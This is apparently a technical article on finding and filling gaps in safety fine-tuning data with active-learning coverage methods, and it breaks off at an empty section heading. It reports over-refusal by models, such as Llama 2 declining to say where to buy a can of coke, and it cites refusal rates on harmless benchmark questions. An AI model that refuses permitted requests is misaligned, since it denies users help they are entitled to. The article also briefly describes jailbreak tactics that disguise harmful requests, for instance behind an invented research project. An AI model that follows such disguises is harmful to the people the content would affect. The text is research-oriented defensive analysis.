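# Measuring and filling gaps in safety fine-tuning data with active learning methods

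## Safety fine-tuning data and what counts as a gap in it

After a language model has learned to write from very large amounts of text, safety fine-tuning trains it further on example requests and responses so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. This training is limited to the examples in its dataset, and every such dataset leaves out some topics and some ways of phrasing a request. Active learning, a branch of machine learning that studies which examples are worth labelling, offers methods for finding these gaps and choosing examples to fill them. Many of these methods look for a core-set, a small subset of the data on which a model learns nearly as well as on the whole.

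### Requests and responses

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the response that the developers want. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable when the request comes up. A few hundred safety examples can have a large effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety pairs into 20,000 pairs from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on the mixture. Harmful answers began to fall with 100 safety pairs and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, though the largest amounts also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Preference training, a related technique, uses two responses to the same request and pushes the model towards the one that people ranked higher.

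A request can be harmful or harmless, and the response can be a refusal or an answer, which gives four types of pair.

| | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Asked for a guide to breaking into a house, the model declines and offers help with something legal | Asked for a list of the worst insults, the model writes one |
| Harmless request | Asked where to buy a can of coke, the model declines to help with illegal substances | Asked how to kill a Python process, the model explains how to stop the program |

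The refusal about coke is a real response from Meta's Llama 2, reported in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Requests like the two in the bottom row are called pseudo-harmful because they are harmless but similar in wording or subject to harmful ones. Refusing them is called over-refusal.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) use an automatic classifier to sort training data into the four types. The responses in their data are all meant to be safe, so in their version "compliance" with a harmful request means a response that engages with the request but contains nothing harmful.

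The scheme is also coarser than current practice at some companies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits safe partial help. A response that explains the general principle but leaves out the dangerous detail fits neither column of the table well, yet most public datasets are still built around those two columns.

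### What the datasets contain

Bianchi and colleagues built their dataset from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by asking people to provoke a model into harmful answers. They drew 2,000 questions at random. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a response, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the responses by hand. Pham and colleagues count 2,483 pairs in the released set, which contains no pseudo-harmful requests.

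*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs with safety labels in 14 harm categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. The paper also reports a figure of 333,963, which counts annotations, an average of 3.34 per pair. The pairs answer only 16,851 distinct prompts, and this number matters most for a study of coverage because more answers to the same question don't add new topics. Annotators marked about 55% of the pairs unsafe, so a developer who wants good responses to imitate has to discard those. Each label applies to the pair as a whole. A harmful question with a proper refusal counts as safe, so the label alone doesn't show whether the question was harmful.

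Many of the prompts in BeaverTails come from the same Anthropic collection, so a subject that Anthropic's recruits never raised is likely to be missing from both datasets. Merging them would do little to fill that gap.

The designers of WildJailbreak planned for harmless requests from the start. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes four parts with about 262,000 pairs in all:

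- 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote across 13 risk categories;
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that share keywords or sensitive subjects with harmful ones, such as where to download copyright-free e-books;
- 82,728 adversarial harmful requests, meaning harmful requests in disguise, for instance behind an invented research project;
- 78,706 adversarial harmless requests, which have the look of a disguise and nothing harmful inside it.

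Language models wrote the adversarial parts by rewriting the plain requests using two to seven jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) taken from real users' conversations. In one harmless example, a question about why left-handed people may struggle in some professions is surrounded by talk of coded language and imaginary rules. The refusals in the adversarial part are copies of those for the plain versions. Because only a few models wrote nearly all the text, the phrasing may be less varied than one would expect from the dataset's size.

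Few datasets have this balance. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine training sets of about 1,000 to 334,000 examples. Four contain only safety data, two only data against over-refusal, and three both, including WildJailbreak and the paper's own 2,400-example set. The older sets remain in use. For example, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) takes a third of its default 10,000-example fine-tuning mixture from WildJailbreak.

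### How safety and over-refusal are tested

Testers need both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. When the requests are disguised, researchers call it the attack success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Robustness means a low unsafe rate on harmful topics and phrasings missing from the training data, which is a harder test than new requests from the same source as that data.

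A classifier, usually a language model, labels each answer, and people rarely read them all. Some studies use a graded score instead of a yes or no. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, trained a model that scores answers from 0 (no harm) to 4.

A classifier that detects harm can't also be used to detect refusals, because a harmless answer may or may not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Python question. "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" and the correct command are both harmless answers, but only the first is an over-refusal. When every safe answer was treated as a refusal, Llama Guard 2, a good harm classifier, scored 64 out of 100 at detecting refusals in answers to XSTest questions. A simple search for refusal phrases scored 71, WildGuard's own classifier 93 and GPT-4 98. Phrase search did better in *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang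 and colleagues, 2024), where it differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only 1.2% and 2.4% on the two models checked. This is probably because the responses in *WildGuard* were full of caveats and half-refusals, and phrase search works well only when models refuse in stock phrases.

Annotators find it harder to agree on whether a response is harmful than on whether it is a refusal. Three annotators labelled the WildGuard test data, and their agreement was 0.50 on harm and 0.72 on refusal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it hard to compare unsafe rates from different judges.

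XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, has 250 hand-written safe questions in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("kill time"), safe targets (weeds in a garden), and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe questions, most of them made by changing a safe question as little as possible, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person". Röttger and colleagues distinguish full refusals from partial ones, in which the model first objects and then helps anyway. Counting partial refusals raises the refusal rate considerably. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

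OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts judged harmless and 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. The harmless set includes a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models of the time refused. To make the harmless set, an open model, Mixtral, wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five borderline ones meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether each one was harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. The share may be higher in the hard subset, since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

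Cui and colleagues built the set partly because XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its questions properly. This is true for large, well-tuned models, but a smaller Llama 3.1 model refused 64% of XSTest's safe questions after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 26,000 harmful requests with safe responses. XSTest is therefore still useful for telling good fine-tuning data from bad.

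To compare datasets by one number, Li and colleagues subtract the average unsafe rate from 1 and call the result recall, subtract the average over-refusal rate from 1 and call it precision, and combine the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The terms don't have their usual statistical meanings here, but the F1 score is useful because it is 0 for a model that refuses every request, which has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.

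### Embeddings, pools and budgets

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. It is produced by a neural network that has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows and equals 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can be used to measure how far a new request is from everything in a training set, or to find the most typical example in a harm category by averaging the category's embeddings and choosing the example nearest the average. They don't directly indicate the right response, since questions about killing a computer process and killing a person may be fairly close together but call for opposite answers.

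In the standard active learning problem, a developer has a pool of unlabelled examples and a budget to label a limited number of them. The method chooses which examples to label and is compared with a random baseline, which draws the same number at random from the pool. For safety data, the label is a judgement of harm or a well-written response, and it can be expensive to obtain. BeaverTails, for example, employed more than 70 annotators.

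Much of the work on safety data differs from this setting because the pool already has its responses, so nobody has to label anything. Pham and colleagues, for example, select 50 to 1,000 of the 2,483 pairs in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set. A small selection there saves training time and may also limit over-refusal. Li and colleagues report that training took about one GPU-hour on their 2,400 examples and 289 GPU-hours on WildJailbreak. The problem of choosing well under a budget is the same in both settings.

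### Three definitions of a gap

The simplest definition of a gap is a topic or phrasing with no training example near it. Applying this definition requires a reference set of requests that the data is supposed to cover, to distinguish relevant omissions from irrelevant ones. Missing phrasings are easier to overlook than missing topics. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the matching instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), it complied with harmful instructions more often. The topics were identical, so a list of harm categories would not have revealed the gap.

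Another definition of a gap uses the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks this activity into many thousands of features, each active on few inputs and often readable as a concept, such as financial fraud. A gap is then a safety-relevant feature that no training example activates. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of features in Alibaba's Qwen models, uses a language model to judge from written descriptions which features matter for safety, then lists those that never activate in the dataset. The measure is deliberately coarse. A feature counts as covered if it activates even weakly in one example, so a covered feature may still have far too few examples to teach the model anything.

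A dataset can pass a coverage check based on distance and fail one based on features. An appendix to *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares features with clusters of embeddings. For example, requests about forged invoices and requests about phishing e-mails might fall into one cluster on fraud. A single phishing example would then be enough for the cluster to count as covered, even if the feature for forged invoices remained inactive. The paper proves that the cluster measure errs at least as often as this happens. But it defines an error as any departure from the feature measure, so the proof cannot show that features are the better guide.

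The definition closest to what developers care about is behavioural. A gap is a kind of request that the trained model still handles wrongly, either by answering something harmful or by refusing something harmless. Such gaps need not coincide with gaps in the data. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions beginning "Do you think that", and even the model without any safety training answered them safely, although its training data had an enormous gap there when measured by distance or features. The reverse happens with pseudo-harmful requests. A model trained on many refusals about killing can refuse to discuss killing weeds, and fixing this requires a different kind of example on the same topic.

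The behavioural definition takes the most work to apply because it requires a trained model, a set of test requests and a reliable judge. It also reveals failures only on the kinds of requests that someone thought to test. The main advantage of distances and features is that they are available before training starts, but their value depends on how well they predict the failures that appear afterwards.

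### Measuring coverage and choosing examples

Measuring coverage and choosing examples are separate tasks, though many papers do both under one name. Measuring compares a dataset with a reference set, or with a list of features or behaviours, to find what share the dataset covers and what is missing. Choosing means selecting a set of examples from a pool within a budget. If the pool lacks a topic, no selection method can supply it, and someone has to write new examples. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steps separate. It measures how widely safety datasets range in wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactic, and then uses a language model to generate two new datasets, one of 26,311 examples and one of 18,773.

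A method can select examples without measuring any gap. One of the methods in Pham and colleagues takes the examples closest to the average embedding of each harm category. These are the most typical cases, whereas a distance measure would look for gaps among the unusual ones. The same measure can also produce very different selections. Li and colleagues count the safety features that a set of prompts activates and add prompts one at a time to raise the count. Long prompts activate more features, so the plain version of this rule favours long jailbreaks, and the model trained on its selections did better against jailbreaks and worse on simple harmful requests. Dividing each prompt's gain in features by its length in words corrected this bias.

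Confusing the tasks also makes results look stronger than they are. *Qwen-Scope* reports that its newly written examples cover 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of examples written without targets. The procedure discarded every example that failed to activate its intended feature, so a figure near 100% was almost guaranteed. The figure confirms that the generator can produce examples that activate the chosen features. Judging whether those were the right features to target requires the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate after training, which *Qwen-Scope* measures on test prompts from WildJailbreak, the same dataset that supplied its training examples.

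## How active learning measures coverage

Researchers in active learning developed their coverage measures on image classifiers, where they could prove theorems connecting gaps in the training data to later errors. One of the two main measures, the covering radius, is the largest distance from any point in the pool to its nearest chosen example. The other, probability coverage, is the share of points that have a chosen example within a fixed distance. Minimising the radius and maximising the share can select very different examples from the same pool, especially when the budget is small.

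### The core-set method

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned to the covering radius because of a practical problem. Older methods asked annotators to label the examples about which the model was least certain. Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, so labels have to arrive in batches, and the most uncertain examples in a pool tend to resemble one another. In their experiments, random sampling did better than an idealised version of the older approach that used the true loss on every unlabelled image. (The loss is a number for how wrong the model's answer is.)

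They therefore looked for an upper limit on the error of a model trained on a chosen subset. Its population risk, meaning its expected loss on new examples from the same source, is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the generalization error, which is the difference between the expected loss on new examples and the average loss on the whole pool;
- the training error, which is the average loss on the chosen examples;
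- the core-set loss, which is the difference between the average loss on the whole pool and the average loss on the chosen examples.

Large networks usually fit their training examples almost perfectly, and on images they also generalize well. Sener and Savarese took the generalization error and the training error to be small for these reasons and concentrated on the core-set loss. Nobody can compute the core-set loss without labels for the whole pool, but they proved an upper bound on it that needs no labels. If δ is the covering radius, then with probability at least 1 − γ

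core-set loss ≤ δ × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + √(L² × log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the size of the pool, C is the number of classes, and L is the largest possible loss. The constant λ₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the input moves, and λ₂ limits how fast the probability of each label can change. The square-root term shrinks as the pool grows and doesn't depend on the choice of examples.

The proof compares each point in the pool with a chosen example at most δ away, where the model is assumed to have zero loss. Moving from the example to the point changes the loss for any fixed label by at most δ × λ₁. The correct label may also differ between the two points. Each of the C label probabilities changes by at most δ × λ₂, and the loss for a wrong label is at most L, so this adds at most δ × λ₂ × L × C. Averaging over the pool gives the part of the bound that depends on δ. The square root comes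 from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent values can be from its expected value.

The bound does not include the number of labelled examples. By this measure, another label is useful only if it reduces the radius. If the worst-covered prompt in the pool were about forged medicines, a hundred more refusals about burglary would add nothing.

Sener and Savarese admit that assuming zero training error isn't entirely realistic. They also proved smoothness only for a loss equal to the Euclidean distance between the predicted and desired class probabilities, but trained their networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) found that the proof needs a stronger assumption than zero training error, which is that the model has zero loss at each chosen example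 for every label the example could have received. For example, if a coin toss decides every label and the developer labels only one example, a model that gives this label to everything has zero training error. Neither the label probabilities nor the model's predictions change with the distance between examples, so the bound is close to zero for a large pool, even though the model is wrong on about half of it.

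### The k-center problem and its greedy algorithm

Choosing a fixed number of examples so that the covering radius is as small as possible is the k-center problem. It is NP-hard, so an exact solution can take impractically long. The usual greedy algorithm is simple:

1. Start from the examples that already have labels or, if there are none, from any example.
2. For every other example in the pool, compute the distance to the nearest chosen one.
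3. Choose the example for which this distance is largest.
4. Update the distances and repeat until the budget runs out.

The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible. To see why, suppose the algorithm starts with no examples, chooses k, and ends with radius r. Those k examples and the point still farthest from them are k + 1 points, each at least r from all the others. For any choice of k centers, at least two of these points share a nearest center, and that center is at least r/2 from one of them, so the radius can't be smaller than r/2.

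The last step relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine similarity) violates. *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which describes how to select speech recordings for fine-tuning with this algorithm, therefore does not claim the guarantee. But as Equilbey notes, the ordinary distance between embeddings scaled to length 1 does satisfy the inequality and ranks neighbours in the same order, so the algorithm chooses the same examples with either measure. Cosine dissimilarity is half the square of that distance, so the guarantee still holds for it, with a factor of 4 instead of 2.

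Always taking the farthest point makes the algorithm prone to picking outliers. Sener and Savarese reduced this problem with a slower method that starts from the greedy solution and may leave up to one point in 10,000 uncovered. It took about six minutes in total to choose 5,000 images, compared with less than two for the greedy algorithm, and slightly improved accuracy. Both versions beat random sampling and the other methods they tried on three standard image datasets. The advantage was smaller on the dataset with 100 classes, which they attribute to the factor C in the bound.

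### Probability coverage

In *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) fix the distance δ in advance and accept that some points will remain uncovered. They draw a ball of radius δ around each chosen example and define coverage as the probability that a new point falls inside at least one ball. A ball is pure if every point in it has the same correct label as its centre, and purity is the share of all points, chosen or not, whose balls are pure.

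Their theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every new point the label of the closest chosen example:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

The proof bounds the errors on uncovered and covered points separately, then adds them. Uncovered points make up a share of 1 − coverage, and at worst the rule gets all of them wrong. A covered point gets the label of its nearest chosen example, which lies within δ. If that label is wrong for the point, the two have different correct labels, so the ball around the point isn't pure. Such points make up a share of at most 1 − purity.

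This argument assumes only that each point has one correct label and that the chosen examples are labeled correctly. It does not require a smooth loss or zero training error. A larger δ raises coverage but lowers purity, so the bound is tightest at an intermediate δ.

The greedy algorithm, ProbCover, counts the uncovered points within δ of each example, chooses the example with the highest count, marks its neighbours as covered, and repeats. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible with the same budget. With a budget of b examples, the shortfall is the difference between that highest coverage and the current coverage. At each step, at least one example in the best selection would reduce the shortfall by at least 1/b of its current size, and the greedy choice reduces it by at least as much. After b steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the highest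 coverage, a fraction that is never more than 1/e.

Choosing δ is harder, because purity depends on labels that nobody has yet. Yehuda and colleagues group the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, treat the clusters as labels, and take the largest δ at which at least 95% of the balls are pure. Safety data would have two classes, refuse and answer, but two clusters of prompts would probably separate subjects or writing styles instead.

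### An example with seven prompts

Suppose seven prompts have embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 on a line, and the budget allows choosing two of them.

To minimise the covering radius with two points, one of them must be 20, because otherwise 20 is at least 15 away from the nearest chosen point. The other should be 2 or 3, which gives a radius of 3. The greedy algorithm, starting at 0, picks 20 next and ends with a radius of 5, which is less than twice the optimum.

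For probability coverage with δ = 1, the best two prompts to choose are those at 1 and 4. The first covers 0, 1 and 2, and the second covers 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 6 of the 7 prompts. The greedy version also covers 6 if it starts with 1 or 4. But the prompts at 2 and 3 cover three each as well, so it may start with one of those, and then it covers only 5.

Suppose that only the prompt at 5 is harmless and the model should refuse the rest. The balls around 4 and 5 contain both kinds of prompt and the other five are pure, so purity is 5/7. Choosing the prompts at 1 and 4 gives a bound of 1/7 + 2/7 = 3/7.

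| | 2 and 20 (k-center) | 1 and 4 (probability coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Covering radius | 3 | 16 |
| Coverage at δ = 1 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| Bound on the error | 5/7 | 3/7 |
| Actual error of the nearest-neighbour rule | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The actual error is the same for both selections. With 1 and 4, the prompt at 5 takes its label from 4, so the rule wrongly refuses it even though it is covered. The prompt at 20 is uncovered, but its nearest chosen example is also 4, so the rule correctly refuses it. No pair of examples avoids every error. Choosing 4 and 5 fixes the over-refusal, but 5 is then the nearest example to 20, so the rule answers a harmful request. Getting all seven prompts right takes three examples, at 4, 5 and 20. A developer can detect the problem at 5 from low purity, but not from coverage alone, and can use low purity to decide where to place harmless examples.

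The 95% threshold would also do badly here, even with the true labels. It would force δ below 1, so each ball would contain only its own centre. Two choices would then cover 2 of 7 prompts, and the bound would rise to 5/7.

### Small and large budgets

With a large budget, the chosen examples can cover the whole pool at a short distance. Coverage is then 1, and the only way to tighten the bound is to shrink the balls so that more of them are pure, as k-center does. With a small budget, covering the whole pool requires balls so large that hardly any are pure, and the bound approaches 1, which makes it uninformative. It then makes more sense to fix a δ with reasonable purity and cover the dense regions first.

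Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with k-center on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ProbCover did better with 100 labels, and also when each method added 1,000 labels to a random 1,000. When each added 5,000 labels to a random 5,000, k-center did better than both ProbCover and random sampling.

Later results for k-center are much worse. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) tested the greedy version on five image datasets, and on average it did worse than random sampling on all five at every budget level. At the largest budgets it trailed by 2.7 to 12 percentage points. K-center may need a large budget to work, but these results show that a large budget is not enough.

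Part of the disagreement may come from how distance is measured. Equilbey tested k-center on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, labeling up to 148 of them. K-center gave lower accuracy than random sampling when distances were computed from raw pixels, but higher accuracy when they were computed from a network retrained after every batch. The second setup is close to how Sener and Savarese used k-center.

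Equilbey also calculated that the bound falls below the largest possible loss, and so becomes informative, only when the radius is less than the smallest distance between two differently labelled points divided by the number of classes. A tighter version of the proof removes the division, but k-center on raw pixels still had to label 89.5% of the digits before the radius was small enough. At that radius, the nearest-neighbour rule already labels the entire pool correctly, so the bound adds no information.

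The proof suggests that the mean distance from each point to its nearest example is a better quantity to minimise than the radius. It replaces these distances with the largest one only at the end, and skipping that step leaves the mean instead of the radius. On the digit images, k-center left a larger mean distance than random sampling because it used its labels on isolated images far from the bulk of the pool. A greedy method that minimises the mean beat random sampling under all eight fixed distances and with the retrained network, but made little difference on artificial data whose classes overlapped. Outliers can still affect the mean, and in the seven-prompt example it too is lower for 2 and 20 (9/7) than for 1 and 4 (20/7).

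Whether an outlier deserves a label depends on its content. The prompt at 20 might be garbled text, or it might be the only request in the pool about a rare and serious harm. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) compared methods on image sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. On these sets, k-center generally did better than random sampling, while ProbCover sometimes lost accuracy as it received more labels. Safety data is probably uneven in the same way, which is a reason to inspect outliers by hand before leaving them uncovered.

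### Soft coverage and uncertainty

A ball with a sharp edge fully covers a point 0.99δ from its center but does not cover a point 1.01δ away. In the seven-prompt example, reducing δ from 1 to 0.99 cuts the coverage of 1 and 4 from 6/7 to 2/7. Bae, Noh and Sutherland found that ProbCover's accuracy depended heavily on δ and that the 95% rule often did not give a good value.

Their alternative replaces the ball with a similarity that falls gradually with distance, usually the Gaussian function exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly similarity declines. The soft coverage of a selection is the average, over all points in the pool, of each point's similarity to its most similar chosen example. With σ = 1, choosing the prompts at 1 and 4 gives a soft coverage of 0.63, and choosing those at 2 and 20 gives 0.50. Changing σ to 0.99 barely changes either value.

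The error bound has the same form, with 1 − soft coverage replacing 1 − coverage, and the average similarity between a point and the most similar point with a different label replacing 1 − purity. If similarity is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside, the bound is exactly that of Yehuda and colleagues. The greedy algorithm, MaxHerding, adds whichever example raises soft coverage most, and it has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee. It did better than ProbCover on most of the image sets tested with small budgets, with σ fixed at 1 throughout. A more exhaustive search for the best selection gained very little and took over ten times as long.

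Another remedy is to keep the sharp ball but change how distance is measured. *Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) measures distance along paths that step from one data point to the next, and raises the length of each step to a power so that long jumps count heavily. With a power of 2, the distance from 0 to 5 in the example is five steps of 1, or 5 in total, while the single jump from 5 to 20 counts as 225. Balls then stretch along dense regions and stop at empty ones. The method outperformed existing ones on most of eight classification datasets. It would help with safety data only if an empty region separated harmful from harmless prompts, and pseudo-harmful requests are difficult because there may be no such region between them and harmful ones.

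Coverage alone doesn't reflect what the model has already learned. Uncertainty Herding multiplies each point's similarity to its nearest chosen example by the model's uncertainty about that point, then averages the results. Covering a point the model is already confident about therefore adds little to the average. One way to measure uncertainty is by how close the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels are.

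The method adapts to the labelling budget in two ways. With few labels, the model's confidence is unreliable, and a calibration step on held-out labels makes the uncertainties nearly equal, so the method reduces to ordinary soft coverage. The method also sets σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. As labels accumulate, σ shrinks until each example covers little more than itself, and the method selects examples by uncertainty alone.

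On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Uncertainty Herding beat random sampling by an average of 5.5 percentage points at small budgets and 2.1 at large ones. MaxHerding was 4.1 points better than random sampling at small budgets but 2.2 worse at large ones. Choosing by uncertainty alone, using the two most probable labels, was 0.3 points worse at small budgets and 1.1 better at large ones. Uncertainty Herding requires the developer to train a model before each batch, so they can no longer measure gaps from the data alone.

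All these methods estimate coverage on the same pool they choose from, so the estimate can be too high for new data. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) discusses this double use. *Uncertainty Herding* proves that the error is small when the pool is much larger than the batch, provided that similarity falls off smoothly, which rules out balls with a sharp cutoff. The proof also assumes that the pool is a random sample of the data the model will receive, but prompts that a company's recruits wrote to provoke a model are not a random sample of what its users will ask.

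### From classifiers to language models

A developer can compute covering radius, mean distance and coverage for prompts as well as for images, because they need only a pool of examples and a distance between them. Purity also requires knowing the right response to each prompt, or at least whether the model should refuse.

The core-set theorem applies poorly to language models because it assumes zero training loss. An image classifier can reach zero loss because each image has only one right label. But many differently worded refusals are right responses to the same harmful request, and a language model has to divide its probability among them, so its loss on any particular wording stays above zero. One can reduce the problem to two labels, refuse and answer, but examples from the two classes may then be very close together. If a safe question in XSTest and its unsafe counterpart have nearly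 identical embeddings, the bound is uninformative unless the covering radius is smaller than the distance between them.

The theorem on probability coverage depends on the nearest-neighbour rule, under which an example affects only the points closest to it. A fine-tuned generator doesn't work that way. In the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiments, a few hundred refusals made a model safer on harmful requests in general. A language model also retains behaviour from its earlier training, so its response to an uncovered prompt may have little to do with the nearest new example. Bae, Noh and Sutherland show that a linear classifier can agree with the nearest-neighbour rule when there is about one example per class and the examples' embeddings are nearly at right angles. A safety dataset with hundreds of refusals on related subjects is far from meeting those conditions.

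Attempts to extend the theory have mostly relied on assumptions that are themselves hard to justify. *SLAP* (2026), a method for pruning instruction data, extends the radius bound to language models but simply assumes that the cross-entropy loss is smooth. *BRIDGE* (2025), a method for training a small model on a larger one's reasoning, gives a coverage guarantee for farthest-first selection in terms of the mean distance. On Equilbey's digits, the same kind of selection left a larger mean distance than random sampling did, so such a guarantee does not necessarily mean that farthest-first selection covers the data better than random sampling.

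*Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) tested the smoothness assumption on a language model. The researchers clustered translation examples using embeddings from BERT, a small text model, and measured the loss of T5, a much larger one, on each example. On average, an example's loss was much closer to that of its cluster's centre than to that of a random example. This gives some support to the idea that embeddings can predict where a model does badly. But the result is an average over translations, and safety data is most difficult where neighbouring prompts need different treatment. The paper's guarantee also covers only the current model's losses, before it trains on the selected examples.

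The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), which clustered three sets of multiple-choice questions by embedding and measured how much the mix of clusters in each selected subset differed from the mix in the full data. Models trained on subsets that differed less were more accurate, with rank correlations between difference and accuracy ranging from −0.71 to −0.90. But these correlations combine subsets of very different sizes. Larger subsets tend to match the full data better and also train better models, so some of the correlation would probably appear even if coverage had no effect of its own.

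They then selected examples for coverage, taking one at random from each of as many clusters as the budget allowed. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as random sampling, which already matched the mix of clusters closely. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of instructions from many domains, selecting for coverage beat random sampling in 11 of 15 combinations of test and subset size and tied in one. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2% for random sampling and 62.2% for training on all the data. On a programming test, it scored 31.8%, compared with 36.5% for random sampling. None of the tests measured refusals. If the pattern holds for safety data, selecting for coverage should help most with a pool that mixes many harms and phrasings, and should improve little on random sampling when all the prompts come from one narrow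 source.

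## Checking a safety dataset with text embeddings

The distances and clusters that guide the choice of new examples can also reveal gaps in a dataset that already exists. The check, or audit, has six steps:

1. Choose a reference set, meaning the requests that the dataset should cover.
2. Compute embeddings for both sets with the same model.
3. Divide the embeddings into clusters, or set a radius within which a training prompt covers a reference prompt.
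4. Calculate how much of the reference set the dataset covers and how its mix of topics differs.
5. List the regions where the dataset has few or no prompts.
6. Read the reference prompts in those regions and decide which ones matter.

### Choosing the reference set

The easiest reference set to obtain is the pool that the dataset came from. Pandia and colleagues used it to measure how well a subset represented the whole pool. But comparing a dataset with its own pool can't show what the pool lacks. If no contributor thought of forged medicines, the pool has no examples about them, yet it still covers 100% of itself. Coverage close to 100% is therefore a reason to check where the reference set came from.

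Published benchmarks can also serve as the reference set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, found that 66% did not state which risks they covered, so a developer may have to work this out before using one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) criticises AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, and XSTest for their highly repetitive prompts. A dataset can cover most of a repetitive benchmark with a few examples of the same form.

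The reference set may share text with the dataset. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that some supposedly separate datasets contained the same raw text with new labels. Measuring one of these against another would give high coverage, but the result would mean little because they share text.

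They also assessed each language separately, because overall figures for a multilingual dataset can hide gaps in one language. The Hausa and Swahili data included nothing written by native speakers about self-harm or sexual content. An embedding audit could easily miss this gap because many multilingual embedding models place translations close together, so an English prompt about self-harm would seem to cover its Hausa equivalent. Auditing each language separately avoids this problem.

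### Measuring against deployment data

For a model already in use, a sample of what its users ask is often the most relevant reference set. *Test-Time Coverage* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to self-driving cars, choosing training clips to match the conditions the car would drive in. A language model first wrote a list of driving concepts as short statements, such as "the road is wet". Another model captioned unlabelled video from the target conditions, and the researchers added any concepts missing from the list. They counted how often each concept appeared in the target video, then added training clips one at a time, each time choosing the clip that brought the selection's concept frequencies closest to those in the target video.

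With as many clips as a hand-picked training set, the selection included 80% of the concepts, compared with 72% for the core-set method and 67% for random sampling. The driving model trained on the selection scored 24.42 on a test of difficult scenes, compared with 23.63 for the core-set method, 20.15 for random sampling and 24.70 for the hand-picked set. With half as many clips, the core-set method was slightly ahead.

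Another of the paper's figures is less convincing. In the first city, 732 of the chosen training clips were within a cosine distance of 0.15 of some test clip, compared with 42 for the core-set method. But those 732 could all resemble the same test clip. Measuring coverage requires counting the test clips that have a training clip nearby.

Matching the target frequencies exactly didn't give the best driving score either. When Chang and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight, the match got worse but the score rose to 26.15.

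Wu and colleagues sorted the harmful requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, into seven categories. Sexual content made up 55% of them and self-harm 2.5%. In a dataset with these proportions, more than half the examples would be about sexual content, although mistakes about self-harm can be much more serious. Records of user requests are therefore better for finding topics than for deciding how many examples each topic needs. They also can't show harms that nobody has asked about yet, so the developer needs a separate list of harms.

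### Computing the embeddings

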